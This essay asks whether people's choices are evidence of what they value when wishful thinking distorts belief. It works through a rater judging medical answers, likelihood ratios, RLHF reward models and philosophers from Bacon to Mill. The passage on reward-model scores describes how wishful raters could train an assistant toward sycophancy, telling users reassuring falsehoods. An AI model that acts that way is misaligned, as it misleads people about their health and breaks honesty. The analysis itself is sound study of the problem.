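# Human preferences as evidence of value when wanting shapes belief

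## What a choice can show about a person's values

Economists infer what shoppers want from what they buy, a practice called revealed preference. Companies that build AI assistants pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train a system to give the kind of answer people chose. Both groups infer that a person values what she chooses. That inference is risky if wanting something to be true makes a person more likely to believe it, because her choice then reflects both her values and her distorted beliefs.

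Suppose a company hires a rater to judge answers to health questions. One question is about a symptom that will not go away. The rater picks a false but reassuring answer, that the symptom is harmless and will pass, over a true but unwelcome one, that it needs tests soon.

Her click is consistent with two explanations. She may value comfort above truth, and prefer that people hear something soothing even when it is wrong. Or she may value truth but believe the reassuring answer because she wants to, perhaps because she has had the same symptom herself. An assistant built to respect what she cares about should soothe people if she values comfort more, but break the bad news if she values truth.

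### Value, considered values, preference and choice

Everyday talk blurs the differences between four things. *Value* is what is in fact good, or good for a person, whether or not anyone wants it. For example, early treatment is good for someone with a serious illness even if she would rather not hear about it. A person's *considered values* are what she would endorse caring about after information and reflection. A *momentary preference* is what she favours when asked, before any such reflection. A *stated choice* is the option she picks, ranks or rates when asked, as distinct from the attitude behind it.

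The record contains only the rater's stated choice. That choice probably matches her preference at the time, though she may have chosen by mistake or followed the company's instructions against her own taste. The two readings differ over her considered values. What is good for the person with the symptom is a further question, since the false answer could harm that person even if the rater would endorse comfort after careful thought.

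If she values truth, we also need a term for what went wrong. A *motivated belief* is one that a person's wants have shifted beyond what the evidence supports, and *wishful thinking* is the kind in which an outcome seems more likely because the person wants it. Medical symptoms leave room for this because a harmless cause and a serious one can produce the same ache. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), an economic theory paper, is about situations like this, where several explanations fit the same information and a person's wants can affect which one she adopts.

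Writers on AI seldom distinguish these notions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that "preference" alone has at least three meanings: a disposition to choose one thing over another, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. The rater could be disposed to click on the reassuring answer without judging it better all things considered. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), which studies AI agents that operate web pages, treats preferences as situational responses to the options on offer and values as higher-order goals that need interpreting in context. This is close to the distinction between momentary preferences and considered values, but it does not require that a person has reflected on their values.

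In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Both figures call for some caution. The team drew its sample from papers that cite four much-cited works, three of them on training from human feedback, so heavy reliance on preferences is roughly what one would expect. The team's readers also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, which comes to about 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a generous correction for these problems would leave many papers that treat preferences as a stand-in for values without arguing that they should.

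### How much one pick tells an observer

An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. The strength of that evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds an observer held beforehand by this ratio gives the odds the observer should hold afterwards.

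Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rater who values comfort picks the reassuring answer with probability 0.9. A rater who values truth and has accurate beliefs picks it with probability 0.2, since even careful people make mistakes about medicine. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. An observer who began with even odds and sees a rater pick the reassuring answer should now give a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or about 0.82, to the hypothesis that the rater values comfort.

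Now suppose the truth-valuing rater is a wishful thinker, who picks the reassuring answer with probability 0.7. The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.7, about 1.29, and the probability that she values comfort falls to 0.56, so the observer learns almost nothing from her choice. An observer who thinks such raters are equally likely to be wishful or not should average 0.2 and 0.7, which gives a probability that she values comfort between those in the two cases.

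| Beliefs of a truth-valuing rater | Chance of the pick if she values comfort | Chance of the pick if she values truth | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability that she values comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Accurate or wishful, with even chances | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Wishful | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 0.56 |

An observer who ignores the distortion is therefore overconfident, reporting 0.82 where 0.56 is right. More data of the same kind makes the mistake worse. Suppose the rater picks the reassuring answer on five such questions, and that her picks are independent once her values and her habits of belief are fixed. An observer who assumes her beliefs are accurate raises 4.5 to the fifth power and ends up above 0.999, while one who allows for wishful thinking ends up at about 0.78.

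Picking the comforting answer is still some evidence of the rater's values in this example, because the ratio of 1.29 is above 1. If wishful thinking had raised the truth-valuing rater's probability of making that pick to 0.9, the ratio would be 1 and the pick would be no evidence of her values. The opposite pick is much stronger evidence. A comfort-valuing rater chooses the true and unwelcome answer with probability 0.1, and a wishful truth-valuing rater chooses it with probability 0.3, so that choice favours truth by 3 to 1 even with wishful thinking. A choice that goes against what a person would like to believe is therefore better evidence of her values than one that goes along with it.

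All of this depends on knowing how strong the distortion is, and in practice the observer isn't given the 0.7. Experiments offer some guidance, but the results are mixed. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* cites work that found wishful thinking about losses but none about gains, with a stronger effect when the evidence was more ambiguous.

### From picks to a training target

AI developers use choices like the rater's in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce what people's comparisons or ratings favour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it on simulated robots and video games. To train behaviour that was hard to specify with a scoring rule, such as a backflip, they showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback was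 enough for the backflip.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same idea to GPT-3, a text-generating model from OpenAI, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. Each ranking was split into pairs, six from four answers and 36 from nine. The team collected only one contractor's opinion on most comparisons, so one person's wish about an answer could enter the data unchecked.

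The next step turns pairs into scores. The usual tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons can show how good an answer is relative to another but not whether it is good.

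Developers then train a *reward model* to predict which output people will prefer. They usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score, and adjust the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Finally, they train the assistant to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The penalty limits how far the assistant can go in exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, but it doesn't correct the direction in which the reward model pushes it.

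When many raters of one type compare the same two answers, the fitted gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the reassuring answer. Raters who value comfort pick it with probability 0.9, which gives it a lead of about 2.2 points. Raters who value truth and have accurate beliefs pick it with probability 0.2, which puts it 1.4 points behind. If raters who value truth think wishfully, the probability is 0.7 and the reassuring answer leads by 0.85 points. Training on that last score would push an assistant towards *sycophancy*, the tendency to say what the user wants to hear or already believes, even though every rater in the pool valued truth.

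Developers do allow for human error, but the standard allowance is for random mistakes rather than wishful thinking. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random answers pull every comparison towards fifty-fifty, so correcting for them moves the scores further apart. For the wishful raters, the correction widens the reassuring answer's lead from 0.85 to about 0.96. It treats the 0.7 as a stronger preference weakened by random error, although the raters' considered values favour the other answer.

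*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes in a parenthesis that the reward model approximates human preferences and that the true reward is unobserved. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged the limitation, writing that their procedure aligns GPT-3 to the "stated preferences" of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. They did not claim that it captures broader human values. They told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, which were what the team really cared about. A rater following the training instruction might well think a soothing answer is the helpful one.

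It would be wrong to conclude that learning from picks generally makes a system less truthful. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for common falsehoods. Often people simply prefer the correct answer. Liu and colleagues use an example in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was, and preferred the answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa to the one that named his predecessor, Jacob Zuma. Few raters have much riding on that question. An average over many such prompts says little about the ones where raters would like a particular answer to be true, and those are the prompts at issue here. (Raters have other failings as well, and their judgements can be unstable for reasons unrelated to wishing.)

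How much the distortion matters also depends on what job the developer gives the rater. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence about facts or about what the community thinks or prefers. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how a system behaves. Designers who want an extension of their own judgement can overrule the health rater once they notice that the answer is false. If they want evidence about medicine, her wish makes her an unreliable source. She may be an excellent source if they want to know which answer the public would pick, since other people are likely to share the wish. And if she has authority, her pick presumably counts despite the wishful belief behind it, much as a misinformed voter's ballot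 does. Coyne finds that Ouyang and colleagues mostly treated their contractors as extensions of themselves, but that the instruction to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" left it unclear whose standard a contractor should apply.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes a person's actions and looks for the goals that would best explain them, without asking her to compare anything. This requires assuming that she acts, at least roughly, in ways that get her what she wants.

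Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common assumption called Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its expected utility, or how good the person expects its results to be. A single number sets how reliably she picks the option she expects to be better, from pure chance to perfect consistency. With two options, this has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with expected utility in place of the score. Expected utility combines how much a person cares about each outcome with how likely she thinks it is, so a program given only her choice gets the two combined.

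*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If the program already has the information that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the better explanation. (De Font-Reaulx uses "value" for a psychological fact about what someone wants, so his "values" are closer to preferences than to what is good.) Ben's mistake is easier to detect than the rater's, because it has nothing to do with his liking for tuna and he will discover it when he opens the can. The rater's belief is biased towards what she wishes were true, and she may never learn that the answer was false. Whether any amount of behaviour could separate belief from value in such cases is a question of *identifiability*, which means whether the data, however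 plentiful, can single out one explanation among those that fit. There are proofs that in some settings it cannot.

Even if a program did separate them, the question of which desires it should serve would remain. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. An assistant with this information could help him get what he wants now, or what he would want if he knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which it should do.

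## Arguments that wanting shapes judgement before truth is decided

The trouble with the health rater is that her wants may shape what she believes. Philosophers have made such claims for four centuries but have meant different things by them. A *causal* claim is that wanting something changes what a person believes. A *constitutive* claim is that being good, or being judged good, consists in being wanted. A *normative* claim is about whether a person may rightly let a want settle what she believes.

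An observer can try to correct for wants that distort the rater's beliefs about facts, such as whether the symptom is harmless. But if judging something good is just a way of wanting it, there may be no distortion to correct in the rater's beliefs about goodness, such as whether a soothing answer is better than a true one.

### Wanting as a cause of false belief

Francis Bacon wrote in *Novum Organum* (1620), a book on how to study nature, that "man always believes more readily that which he prefers". He compared the understanding to a light that the will and the passions tint. In each of his examples, a want makes people stop investigating an idea or avoid it. They reject difficult ideas because they lack the patience to investigate, sober ones because these limit their hopes, and paradoxes for fear of what others will think.

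Once people have adopted an opinion, perhaps because it pleases them, they collect whatever supports it and ignore or explain away the rest. Bacon tells of a man who visited a temple where survivors of shipwrecks had hung tablets to thank the gods. When asked whether he now admitted the gods' power, the man asked where the tablets were for those who had made vows and drowned. Bacon adds that people notice confirming cases more than failures even when they are not eager for the conclusion. A rater who overlooks evidence against an answer may therefore not be thinking wishfully.

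This is a causal claim about factual beliefs. Bacon thought the fault was part of human nature, but he did not conclude that knowledge is impossible. He wrote that sceptics destroy the authority of the senses, whereas he wanted to help the senses with a method of induction. The method builds up gradually from particular observations and gives special weight to cases that count against a rule. He also advised anyone studying nature to suspect whatever particularly captivates them.

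Bacon had little faith in greater effort or larger numbers of people. He wrote that people trying to move an obelisk with their bare hands would be foolish to send for more workers, or stronger ones, when they need machinery. He also gave little weight to agreement, since people who all went mad in the same way might agree quite well. Similarly, if a company responds to wishful raters by hiring more raters who share the wish, their average will settle on the wrong answer. Bacon wanted procedures that work no matter who carries them out, as a compass lets anyone draw a circle. Checking medical answers against test results would be one such procedure.

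If he is right, the rater's choice is biased evidence of what she cares about, and an observer who can estimate the bias can allow for it.

### How a want can steer a search

In *Valence & Beliefs*, a post in a series on motivation and the brain, Steven Byrnes proposes a mechanism that explains why preferences bias people's beliefs and why people still don't believe far more pleasant things than they do. He uses *valence* to mean how appealing or unappealing a thought is to the person having it. People tend to keep thoughts with positive valence and drop those with negative valence.

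On Byrnes's account, the brain learns about the world by predicting what it will sense next and correcting itself when a prediction fails. Someone who opens an empty wallet stops expecting to find cash in it, however much she wants the money, because wanting does not directly change her belief.

Wanting to believe something affects what a person looks at, reads and thinks about, and they learn from those things. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He couldn't just decide to believe it, but he could search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories, and avoid thinking too hard about what he was doing. Ordinary learning would then give him a sincere belief.

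People can avoid arguments against their beliefs without planning to. They learn from experience that taking a good argument seriously sometimes leads to doubt. If a person would hate to doubt something, an argument against it becomes unappealing before she reads it, so she probably won't.

The same thing can happen in thought alone. Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the open coconut in mind while she works out how to open it, and its appeal carries over to the thoughts along the way, so she keeps going. Suppose she has designed a gadget and tries to think of ways it could fail. She has to keep failure in mind, which makes every step unpleasant, so she stops at the first excuse. She ends up imagining many ways things could go well and few ways they could go badly. Organisations often have a separate "red team" look for faults, and Byrnes points out that its members have the advantage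 of wanting the plan to fail.

The health rater might easily think of harmless causes for the symptom, such as a pulled muscle, and give up early on serious ones. She then judges the two answers against what came to mind. Her judgement could be quite reasonable given those thoughts, because what she wants had already influenced which thoughts she had. Telling her to weigh the evidence carefully would then do little, but asking her to name some serious causes before she chooses might help more.

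Byrnes also explains why people are realistic about many things. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because those who are wrong get wet and learn to check. But false beliefs about politics seldom harm the believer directly. The rater's situation is closer to the political one, since she may never find out that the answer was false.

A parent whose child is late home imagines an injury, an arrest and a murder without wanting any of them. Byrnes accepts this as a counterexample to his account of brainstorming. He attributes it to involuntary attention, with anxiety keeping the parent's mind on what they fear, much as an itch would hold their attention.

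People worry about their health, and that anxiety affects how to read the rater's choices. In the earlier example, picking the unwelcome answer favoured the view that she values truth by 3 to 1, even with wishful thinking. But an anxious rater may be unable to believe the soothing answer, so it would give her no comfort. If anxiety makes a rater who values comfort as likely to pick the unwelcome answer as one who values truth, the pick is no evidence of which she values. An observer has to know whether a topic invites hope or dread before deciding which way to correct for the rater's bias.

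Byrnes argues from everyday examples and a theory of the brain, and offers the brainstorming story as one possible model. Only experiments can show how strong the effect is.

He also argues that people sort things into categories partly by how they feel about them. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may say that Scientology isn't really a religion. When a survey asks how beneficial food preservatives are, some people may instead answer whether preservatives are good on the whole. A rater asked which medical answer is more accurate could likewise report which one she likes, without holding any false belief about medicine. Clearer instructions might fix that misunderstanding, but probably not wishful thinking.

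### Judging a thing good because one wants it

In *Ethics* (1677), the Dutch philosopher Spinoza made a claim about goodness rather than facts. He argued that "we deem a thing to be good, because we strive for it". He rejected the usual view at the time, that people want things because they judge them good. Aquinas held that the will desires something because it is good, and Descartes traced the passions to beliefs about what is good or bad for us.

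Spinoza derived his claim from a theory of what things are. He argued that a thing contains nothing that could destroy it, so everything strives, as far as it can, to go on existing. This striving is the thing's essence. In human beings it takes the form of appetite, and desire is appetite that a person is conscious of. Wanting is therefore part of what a person is, and does not depend on first judging something to be good.

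An obvious objection is that a patient may start to want a bitter medicine only after her doctor convinces her that it will do her good. A defender of Spinoza can reply that she already wanted to be healthy, and that the doctor changed only her belief about what would make her healthy. *Desire in Spinoza's Value Epistemology* (Moauro, 2025) gives a similar example, in which someone with no craving for leafy greens may judge them good because she wants to stay healthy.

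Scholars disagree about what "because" means in Spinoza's claim. Wanting something might merely cause a person to judge it good, or it might make the thing good. Some scholars think he held that goodness is objective and consists in whatever increases a person's power to act. They propose that desires are evidence of goodness; Steven Nadler, for example, calls desire a "reliable indicator" of it. On that reading, Spinoza held something close to the *evidential view*, which is that preferences are fallible indicators of value and don't make anything valuable.

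Moauro argues that this reading does not fit the text. Spinoza held that every judgement of goodness exists because of some desire, and that no desire exists because of such a judgement. To treat a desire as evidence, a person must also believe that desires reliably point to good things, just as treating a fever as a sign of infection requires knowing that the two go together. Not everyone believes this. Spinoza himself described superstitious people who think that whatever brings sadness is good. And no one could believe it before having an idea of the good, which Spinoza thought people first get from joy and sadness.

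A defender of the evidential reading could say instead that joy itself presents its cause as good, so no further belief is needed. Moauro replies that joy would then already contain a judgement of goodness. Since joy gives rise to desire in Spinoza's system, the judgement would come before the desire, which is the order Spinoza denied.

This is a strong case about one passage, but it does not settle what Spinoza thought value is. As Moauro acknowledges, later parts of the *Ethics* suggest that not everything people desire is good and that the highest good lies in perfecting the intellect.

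Taken strictly, though, the passage implies that people have no judgement of goodness independent of their wants, so a preference cannot report one. If the rater picks the soothing answer and then says it really is the better one, both the pick and the reply come from her wants, so the reply is not an independent check. Her preference is part of what makes the answer good for her if goodness consists in being wanted. If goodness is something else, her preference may still accompany it, as hunger usually accompanies a need for food, but she could not find out whether it does by consulting her own sense of what is good.

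Even on this strict account, people can be wrong about facts. A greedy man may wrongly think that money will make him secure, and the rater may be wrong about the symptom. A person's desires can also conflict. Spinoza wrote that people ruled by emotion often see what is better for them and do what is worse. Presumably one desire produces the judgement while a stronger one causes the action. A choice would then show which desire was strongest at that moment, and the person might side with a different one after reflection. Her considered values can therefore differ from her momentary preference even if all her judgements of goodness come from desires.

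### When a wish may settle a belief

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford asked whether people have a right to beliefs shaped by what they want. He imagined a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship that is about to carry emigrants, but an overhaul would be expensive. The owner reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence, and dismisses his suspicions about the builders, until he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks and he collects the insurance.

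Clifford held the owner guilty of the deaths and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because the owner had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford's rule was that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

This is a normative claim about beliefs of every kind, but it depends partly on a causal one. Clifford thought that a person who even wishes to hold a belief cannot investigate it as fairly as a person in real doubt. So although he agreed that the owner has a duty to inspect the ship, he did not think that having it inspected would leave the owner free to believe what he likes.

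The rule may demand too much if applied strictly. Van Inwagen notes in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* that some philosophers think it leads to questions nobody can answer, such as what evidence anyone has that her senses are reliable. But Clifford allowed people to act on probabilities without believing, so a rater could follow his rule by picking the answer more likely to be right while keeping an open mind about whether it is.

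In *The Will to Believe* (1897), the American philosopher and psychologist William James agreed that hope, fear and partisanship influence what people believe. He also agreed that people cannot believe things at will. For example, nobody can make herself feel certain that the two one-dollar bills in her pocket add up to a hundred dollars. But he denied that it is always wrong for people to let their wants determine what they believe.

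James set four conditions for letting a person's "passional nature" decide between two beliefs. The choice must be *live*, meaning that both beliefs strike her as real possibilities. It must be *forced*, meaning that she cannot avoid choosing. It must be *momentous*, meaning that much is at stake, the chance will not come again, and she cannot change her mind later. And the question must by its nature be one that evidence cannot settle. When all four conditions hold, he argued, her passional nature not only may decide but must, because leaving the question open is also a decision and carries the same risk of missing the truth.

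The argument depends on separating two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors. A person who believes nothing avoids every error but misses every truth. Evidence alone does not determine how to balance the two aims. James thought Clifford's caution expressed a fear of being duped, which is itself a passion.

James seems right about the balance, but his permission does not cover the health rater, because medical tests can settle whether the symptom is harmless. If the company makes her pick one of the two answers, she still doesn't have to believe it. He thought that in scientific questions it is almost always wiser to wait for the evidence.

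James had other questions in mind, including moral ones. Science can establish what exists, he wrote, but to compare the worth of things people must consult what Pascal called the heart. He also described cases where believing something helps to make it true. A person who trusts that a new acquaintance likes her will behave more warmly, and the acquaintance is then more likely to like her. Passengers on a train could overpower a few robbers if each expected the others to join in. An observer who dismissed these beliefs as wishful would underestimate how likely they are to come true. The rater's wish, by contrast, cannot change what caused the symptom.

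Critics have long accused James of permitting wishful thinking. Hunter Brown, in a dissertation defending him, answers partly that James required an option to be live. That requirement gives limited protection, because James also thought that people's past hopes, fears and loyalties largely determine which options are live for them. Someone whose wishes have already made the unwelcome possibility seem absurd will not notice that she has a choice. The requirement that evidence be unable to settle the question is a better safeguard.

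When all the conditions hold, a person's choice is good evidence of what she cares about. Her wish has not led her to misread the evidence, because the evidence could not have decided the matter. But having a right to a belief does not make it likely to be true, so whether what she cares about is good remains a separate question.

### From influence to error

People's judgements can track the truth even when they care about the answer. Here, a judgement tracks the truth if a person is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Wanting a conclusion to be true can make her more likely to reach it in both cases, yet she may still be more likely to reach it when it is true.

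Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rater with no wish either way judges 90% of harmless symptoms and 20% of serious ones to be harmless. Her verdict of "harmless" is 4.5 times as likely when the symptom is harmless as when it is serious. Now suppose that wishing turns half of her "serious" verdicts into "harmless" ones, whether or not they were correct. She now judges 95% of harmless symptoms and 60% of serious ones to be harmless.

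| Rater | "Harmless" verdicts on harmless symptoms | "Harmless" verdicts on serious symptoms | Strength of a "harmless" verdict | Strength of a "serious" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wish | 90% | 20% | 4.5 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Wishful | 95% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

Her reassuring verdicts have become weak evidence, though still better than none. Her warnings are rarer but as reliable as before.

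An observer who knows the size of the effect can discount her reassurance. Starting from even odds, he should put the probability that the symptom is harmless at 0.61 after she says "harmless", compared with 0.82 if a rater without the wish had said it. But the discount can't restore the warnings she would otherwise have given. If wishing had turned every "serious" verdict into a "harmless" one, her verdicts would carry no information. Whether her judgement tracks the truth depends on how strong the effect is, which can't be established by philosophical argument alone.

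Caring about the answer can also make a person a better judge. James thought that someone with no interest in the result makes a hopeless investigator, and that the best investigator combines an eager interest in one side with an equally keen fear of being deceived. A rater who has had the symptom may read both answers closely and notice bad advice that a bored colleague would miss. She has a reason to look for evidence on both sides if she wants to know whether the symptom is serious, but on only one side if she wants it to be harmless. Clifford would doubt that she could keep her wish for it to be harmless from interfering with her wish to know. Both he and James supported their views only with examples.

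Feelings can also carry information. Byrnes notes that good qualities often go together, so a company known for excellent mufflers probably makes decent tyres too. A favourable impression of the company is therefore evidence, though not strong evidence, that its tyres are good.

To estimate a discount, an observer needs cases where he already knows the right answer. For factual questions he can often get them. The company could show raters symptoms whose causes doctors have established, and count how often the raters err towards the answer they would like. Judgements of goodness are harder to test this way, because the observer would need cases where he could tell what is good without relying on what anyone wants. On the strict reading of Spinoza, nobody could assemble such cases, because whoever chose them would also be judging from desire. Even someone who rejects Spinoza's view has to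 trust some judgements of value before using them to correct others. Debunking arguments put that trust in doubt by inferring from the origin of such judgements that they are unreliable.

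## Arguments over whether preferences are evidence of value

Anyone who wants to correct people's judgements of value has to begin by trusting some of them. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people's desires are "the sole evidence" that anything is desirable. He compared this to sight and hearing, writing that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it.

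Mill used the idea that desire is evidence of value to defend the view that happiness is the only thing good as an end. He argued that each person desires her own happiness, so her happiness is a good to her. To show that nothing else is good for its own sake, he had to argue that people want other things only as means to happiness or as parts of it. Money starts out as a means, for example, but a miser comes to want it for itself. Mill answered that money has then become part of the miser's happiness, because having it makes him happy or because he thinks it would. In the second case, his desire may rest on a false belief about what will make him happy.

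The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Mill's comparison with sight fails. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worth desiring, just as "detestable" means deserving to be detested. People want many things they ought not to want, so wanting something does not make it good. Moore thought Mill had treated "good" as another word for "desired".

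Mill's own word was "evidence", however, and evidence for a thing is not the thing itself. *Mill's Utilitarianism*, an introductory essay to a volume of his collected works, reads the remark as being about evidence and asks separately what that evidence shows. If Mill meant this, he held an early form of the evidential view, and Moore's point about the word "desirable" does not refute him. He still needed to explain why wanting something should go along with its being good. People trust footprints as evidence that someone has walked past because they have seen feet make them. If desire is the only evidence of value, nobody can compare desire with value in this way, and people can only check one desire against another.

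Mill thought some desires were better evidence of value than others. He wrote that what results from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". By that reasoning, if a rater always clicks on the longer answer out of habit, those clicks are no evidence of its merits. Mill also proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. In *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, Gibbs (1986) interprets Mill as holding that only experienced and competent assessors can measure either the quality or the quantity of a pleasure. Mill accepted that such people sometimes choose the lesser pleasure out of weakness, and ruin their health while knowing that health is the greater good. He therefore relied on their verdicts rather than on each of their choices.

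This test accounts for people who don't know what they are missing, but it does less to correct for motivated belief. Someone who has spent twenty years learning to appreciate opera knows both opera and pop songs, but she also has a motive to believe that those years were not wasted. If most experienced opera-goers share that motive, their agreement is weaker evidence of opera's value than it seems.

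### Desires compared with perceptions

The philosopher Graham Oddie offers the explanation that Mill needed. His central claim, according to Chappell's (2007) review of his book *Value, Reality and Desire*, is that desires are experiences of value. For a person to desire something is for it to seem good to her, much as a rose seems red to someone looking at it. Oddie believes that values are real and affect people causally, so a desire can be a way of finding out what is good.

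Oddie treats desires, like perceptions, as evidence that other evidence can defeat. If a rose looks red, a person may reasonably believe it is red until she has a reason to doubt it, such as noticing that a red lamp is shining on it. He also uses perspective to explain why people want different things. A near tree looks bigger than a distant one without anybody making a mistake, and two parents who each want their own child to win a prize may likewise be responding to similar goods from different positions.

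Some desires are hard to reconcile with the view that desiring something is experiencing it as good. Shakespeare's Iago hates Othello for his goodness, and Milton's Satan resolves to make evil his good. Oddie answers that Satan may want a thing while judging it evil, but not while it strikes him as evil. Chappell finds this description awkward and suggests a weaker claim, that desiring something is typically experiencing it as good. The evidential view needs only the weaker claim, since desires can be useful evidence of value even if they are sometimes mistaken.

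Another objection to comparing desires with perceptions is that perceptions respond less to evidence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even after a person has measured them. But someone who wants a coffee may lose the desire when she remembers that a third cup before noon makes her sick. The philosopher Alex Gregory concludes that a desire is a belief about what one has reason to do. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, defends the comparison with perception by arguing that a desire depends on how a person already represents its object, so new evidence can change the desire indirectly by changing that representation.

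This helps to locate the error in a case of wishful thinking. Suppose the person with the lasting symptom is deciding for herself whether to have tests or wait, and she wants to wait because she thinks the symptom is harmless. If it were, waiting might well be best for her, so her sense of what is good may be sound. Her mistake is about the symptom, and her wish to be well is part of the reason for it. An observer who takes her desire to wait as fresh evidence that waiting is good for her has mistaken the effect of a wish for an experience of value. She is also in a worse position to notice the distortion than someone under a red lamp, because she may have nothing like the lamp to alert her.

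### When preferences indicate what is good for a person

In cost–benefit analysis, economists judge whether a policy improves people's *welfare*, or how well their lives go for them, by how far it satisfies their preferences. They measure those preferences by what people would pay. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, concede that welfare is not the same as satisfied preferences. People care about things other than their own interests, and false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman and McPherson still defend the practice, arguing that preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for people when those people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Economists can use this evidence without first deciding which philosophical theory of welfare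 is correct.

In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch spells out three conditions from Hausman's later statements of the view. The person must have true beliefs about her options, be competent at evaluating what is good for her, and be choosing for her own benefit. Hersch illustrates them with a drink that contains arsenic. Someone who meets all three will refuse it. Someone who fails one might drink it because she doesn't know what arsenic is, or because she is in a fragile state and wrongly thinks death would be good for her. She might also drink it knowingly, to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions contains the same poison. Her choice is not evidence that the drink is good for her in any of these cases.

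The health rater does not meet the last condition, because she is choosing an answer for strangers. The account is a better fit for the patient, who is deciding about her own tests.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that Hausman and McPherson have not shown self-interested preferences to be reliable enough, or to be the best evidence available. The phrase "reasonably good judges" covers a wide range. If a person picks the better of two options 60% of the time, whichever one it is, her choice favours the option she picked by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 if she picks the better option 95% of the time. A policy-maker should treat choices at these two levels of reliability very differently, even though both are better than chance.

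Hersch also argues that economists need some idea of what is good for people before they can tell whether people are good judges of their own welfare. Hausman relies on platitudes here, such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it. But platitudes cover the easy cases, in which nobody needs to study choices. In harder cases, such as whether the law should require people to have health insurance, policy-makers would have to assume that people judge as well as they do in the easy ones. Hersch grants this assumption for the sake of argument, but points out that platitudes support other measures just as well, including life expectancy and surveys of life satisfaction. When those measures disagree with people's choices, Hausman's account gives no reason to favor the choices.

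Hersch's argument weakens the claim that preferences deserve priority, but they can still be one kind of evidence among several. Disagreement between measures can be useful. If people say they prefer to skip a screening test, but those who skip it are less satisfied with their lives years later, an observer has a reason to look for a mistake.

The assumption that Hersch grants is harder to accept where people have something to fear. A person may be an excellent judge of which shoes suit her but a poor judge of whether to have a lump examined, because she wants to believe the lump is harmless and has no similar wish about the shoes. Her good record with shoes, groceries and holidays is therefore weak evidence that she will decide well about the lump.

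### Why more information may not help

The wording of the conditions determines which one motivated belief breaks. If people must have true beliefs, the wishful patient fails, because she is wrong about what will happen if she waits. If they need only adequate information, she may pass, since she could have every relevant leaflet. In that case she fails on competence, because she misjudges what the leaflets show, though her concern for her own interests can remain intact.

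The wording matters because it suggests different remedies. Someone who is merely ignorant needs information, but more information may not help someone who judges it by whether she likes it.

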